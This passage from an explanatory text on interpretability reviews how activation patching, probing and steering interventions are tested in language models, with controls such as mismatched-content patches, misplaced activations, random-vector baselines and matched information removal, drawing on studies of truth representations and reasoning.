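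Patching also doesn't show what the effective activation represents. It could encode truth, a close association between Toronto and Canada, or how probable the text is. For simple statements about cities, truth correlates at 0.85 with the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text. For negated statements the correlation is −0.63, so including both kinds helps separate truth from probability. As a further check, Marks and Tegmark built a set of nonfactual texts with likely or unlikely endings.

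In LLaMA-2-13B, they found that the direction from false to true for statements of the form "x is larger than y" was opposite to the direction for "x is smaller than y". A probe trained on one form could therefore give reversed answers on the other, even though patching had selected the position it read. In LLaMA-2-70B, both forms separated along a common direction.

Intervening along the probe's direction addresses the question more directly than patching the whole activation. Marks and Tegmark report that such interventions made models treat false statements as true and vice versa. But the best site for intervening can differ from the best one for probing. In Rios-Sialer and colleagues' study of short-term and long-term choices, the probe was most accurate at layer 26, while adding a direction to the activations shifted choices most at layers 19 to 22. In much of the region they located,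 a probe could also read an unrelated property, the reliability of a chain of reasoning, with over 95% accuracy.

### Controls for a patch

One control is to patch in an activation saved from an unrelated prompt with the same template and length. If the output still moves toward the clean answer, the patch is transferring position or format, or is disrupting the model. Using a similar control, Gilg and colleagues found that their patch partly transferred a position in the list of tasks. Cheng and Zhang found that activations from random sources never produced the other task.

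A stricter control keeps the token and its index and changes only the statement's content. In the Chicago example, a researcher could patch in the activation at the period from another true statement, such as "The city of Lagos is in Nigeria", and then from another false one. If the activation represents truth, the first patch should move the answer toward "TRUE" and the second should not. Any effect the two patches share must come from something other than truth, such as position, format or the loss of the original activation.

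Cheng and Zhang tried a related control, putting the right activations in the wrong positions. They report no transfer in the text, but their table gives 55% for one pair of tasks, compared with 95% when the positions were right. For that pair, the misplaced activations still produced much of the effect.

A random-vector control tests whether any change of the same size would have the same effect as the patch. The patch changes the activation by d = h_clean − h_corrupted, so the control adds a random vector with the same length as d. Noise of matched size had no effect in Cheng and Zhang's experiments. But this control is weak, as random probe directions are, because most random directions have little effect on the model. A stronger control would add the difference between two unrelated prompts' activations at the same token, rescaled to the length of d.

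Mo and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline matters. At layer 8, adding or subtracting a learned direction changed whether the model treated an invented drug as real in 76% to 84% of the clear cases. A random direction had almost no effect, but the average difference between the two kinds of example reached 30% in the comparison where the learned direction reached 76%.

When the intervention removes information, the control should remove an equal amount. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a small model on two-step questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" They repeatedly removed the directions from which a probe could identify the mentor, put the altered activations back into the model and found that it did worse, even on answers it had memorized. One baseline removed a single random direction and the other a single average direction.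 Performance dropped less in these baselines, but part of that difference could come from removing fewer directions.

A patch can also transfer the inputs needed to compute an answer without the answer itself. If an activation contains the numbers 3 and 4, later layers can add them, so a patch that makes the model write "7" doesn't show that the activation already contained 7. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) swaps activations at two positions before a model writes out its reasoning, and controls for copying. It finds no evidence that the model has computed an intermediate result by then, but concludes that the swap can't settle the question at those positions.
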